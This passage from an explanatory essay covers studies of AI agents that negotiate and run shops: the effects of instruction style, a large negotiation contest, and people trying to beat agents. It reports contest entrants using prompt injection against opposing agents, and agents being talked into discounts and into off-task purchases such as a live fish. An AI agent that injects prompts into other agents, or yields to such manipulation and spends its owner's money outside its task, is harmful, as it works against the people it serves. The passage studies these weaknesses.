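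The fairness scores are better evidence because they come from many more deals. They suggest that owners who see only the final price are unlikely to notice that their agent is weak. The bicycle's seller would have had no reason to complain about $38 without seeing that the same buyer had paid $65 in another copy of the market, a comparison that isn't available in ordinary commerce.

### Aggressive instructions and friendly ones

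Some employees told their agents to bargain hard and open with very low offers, and others asked them to be pleasant to colleagues. Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of the aggressive instructions. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had set asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and controlling for those prices removed almost all of the difference. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others (p = 0.778).

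These results are too imprecise to show that aggression makes no difference. The buyers' p-value implies a 95% interval from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50, wide enough to include a saving as large as the $2.45 advantage of having Opus as a buyer. For the chance of a sale, the interval runs from about 8 percentage points lower to 18 higher. The effect of the model was easier to detect because the trial tested both models on many of the same people and goods, whereas each person gave only one set of instructions.

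People also chose their own instructions, so the aggressive and friendly groups may have differed in other ways. The adjustment for asking prices may remove a real effect, because a high opening price is itself a hard-bargaining tactic. If it works as an anchor, the adjusted comparison captures only the tone of the messages.

The setting was friendly too. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, were spending money Anthropic had given them, and would meet to hand over the goods. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. An instruction to "negotiate hard" is much milder than the scripted insults and anger in the persona experiments, and no agent had a reason to lie about its goods.

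A much larger contest did find differences between styles. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents, which then bargained with one another in well over 100,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, including reaching deals. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share of the value in the deals they reached. This fits the personality experiments with GPT-4, in which disagreeable agents got better terms but lost more deals.

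Some entrants also used prompt injection to attack the opposing agent. The competition gave them an incentive to win that Anthropic's employees did not have. But the entrants chose their own tactics, and a person who writes warm instructions may also write better ones in other respects. The contest shows which styles were associated with success, but isolating the effect of warmth would require a controlled test that changes only the warmth of a set of instructions.

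### People who set out to beat the agent

Well before these markets existed, Schneider, Haag and Kruse's *Negotiating with LLMs* (2023) reported a trial in which more than 40 people haggled over a price with a language model. Some got a discount by inventing defects in the product, which the model could not check. Prices varied widely between people, so the result depended heavily on who was negotiating with the model. That model is long obsolete, but a seller that cannot inspect its own goods is still vulnerable to lies about their quality, just as a buyer would be.

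Later trials put agents in charge of real shops. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines that the company had installed by that month in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers could send them requests. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran such a shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It was told to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy, but employees talked it into discounts.

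Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* were less gentle with Anthropic's vending agent when it came to their newsroom in late 2025, and tried to find out what they could talk it into. They persuaded it to buy a PlayStation, wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's report on the later simulations. None of these suits an office vending machine, and no simulated supplier or rival had asked for one.

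The main advantage of trials with people is that people invent new tactics. A scripted adversary uses only the tactics its author gave it, and an optimised one searches within a game with fixed moves. Reporters can try something absurd, see what happens and share the trick with colleagues.

However, the newsroom trial had no control, such as a similar office whose staff simply bought snacks, so it is unclear how much the agent lost to manipulation and how much to poor shopkeeping. The reporters also had unusual motives, since a ridiculous purchase made a better story and cost them nothing. Most customers would have less time to manipulate the agent, and a professional fraudster would choose goods that are easier to resell.

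A simple software block on sales below cost would have prevented some of the damage, however persuasive the customer. It would not have helped the agent decide what to stock, including whether to order the fish.
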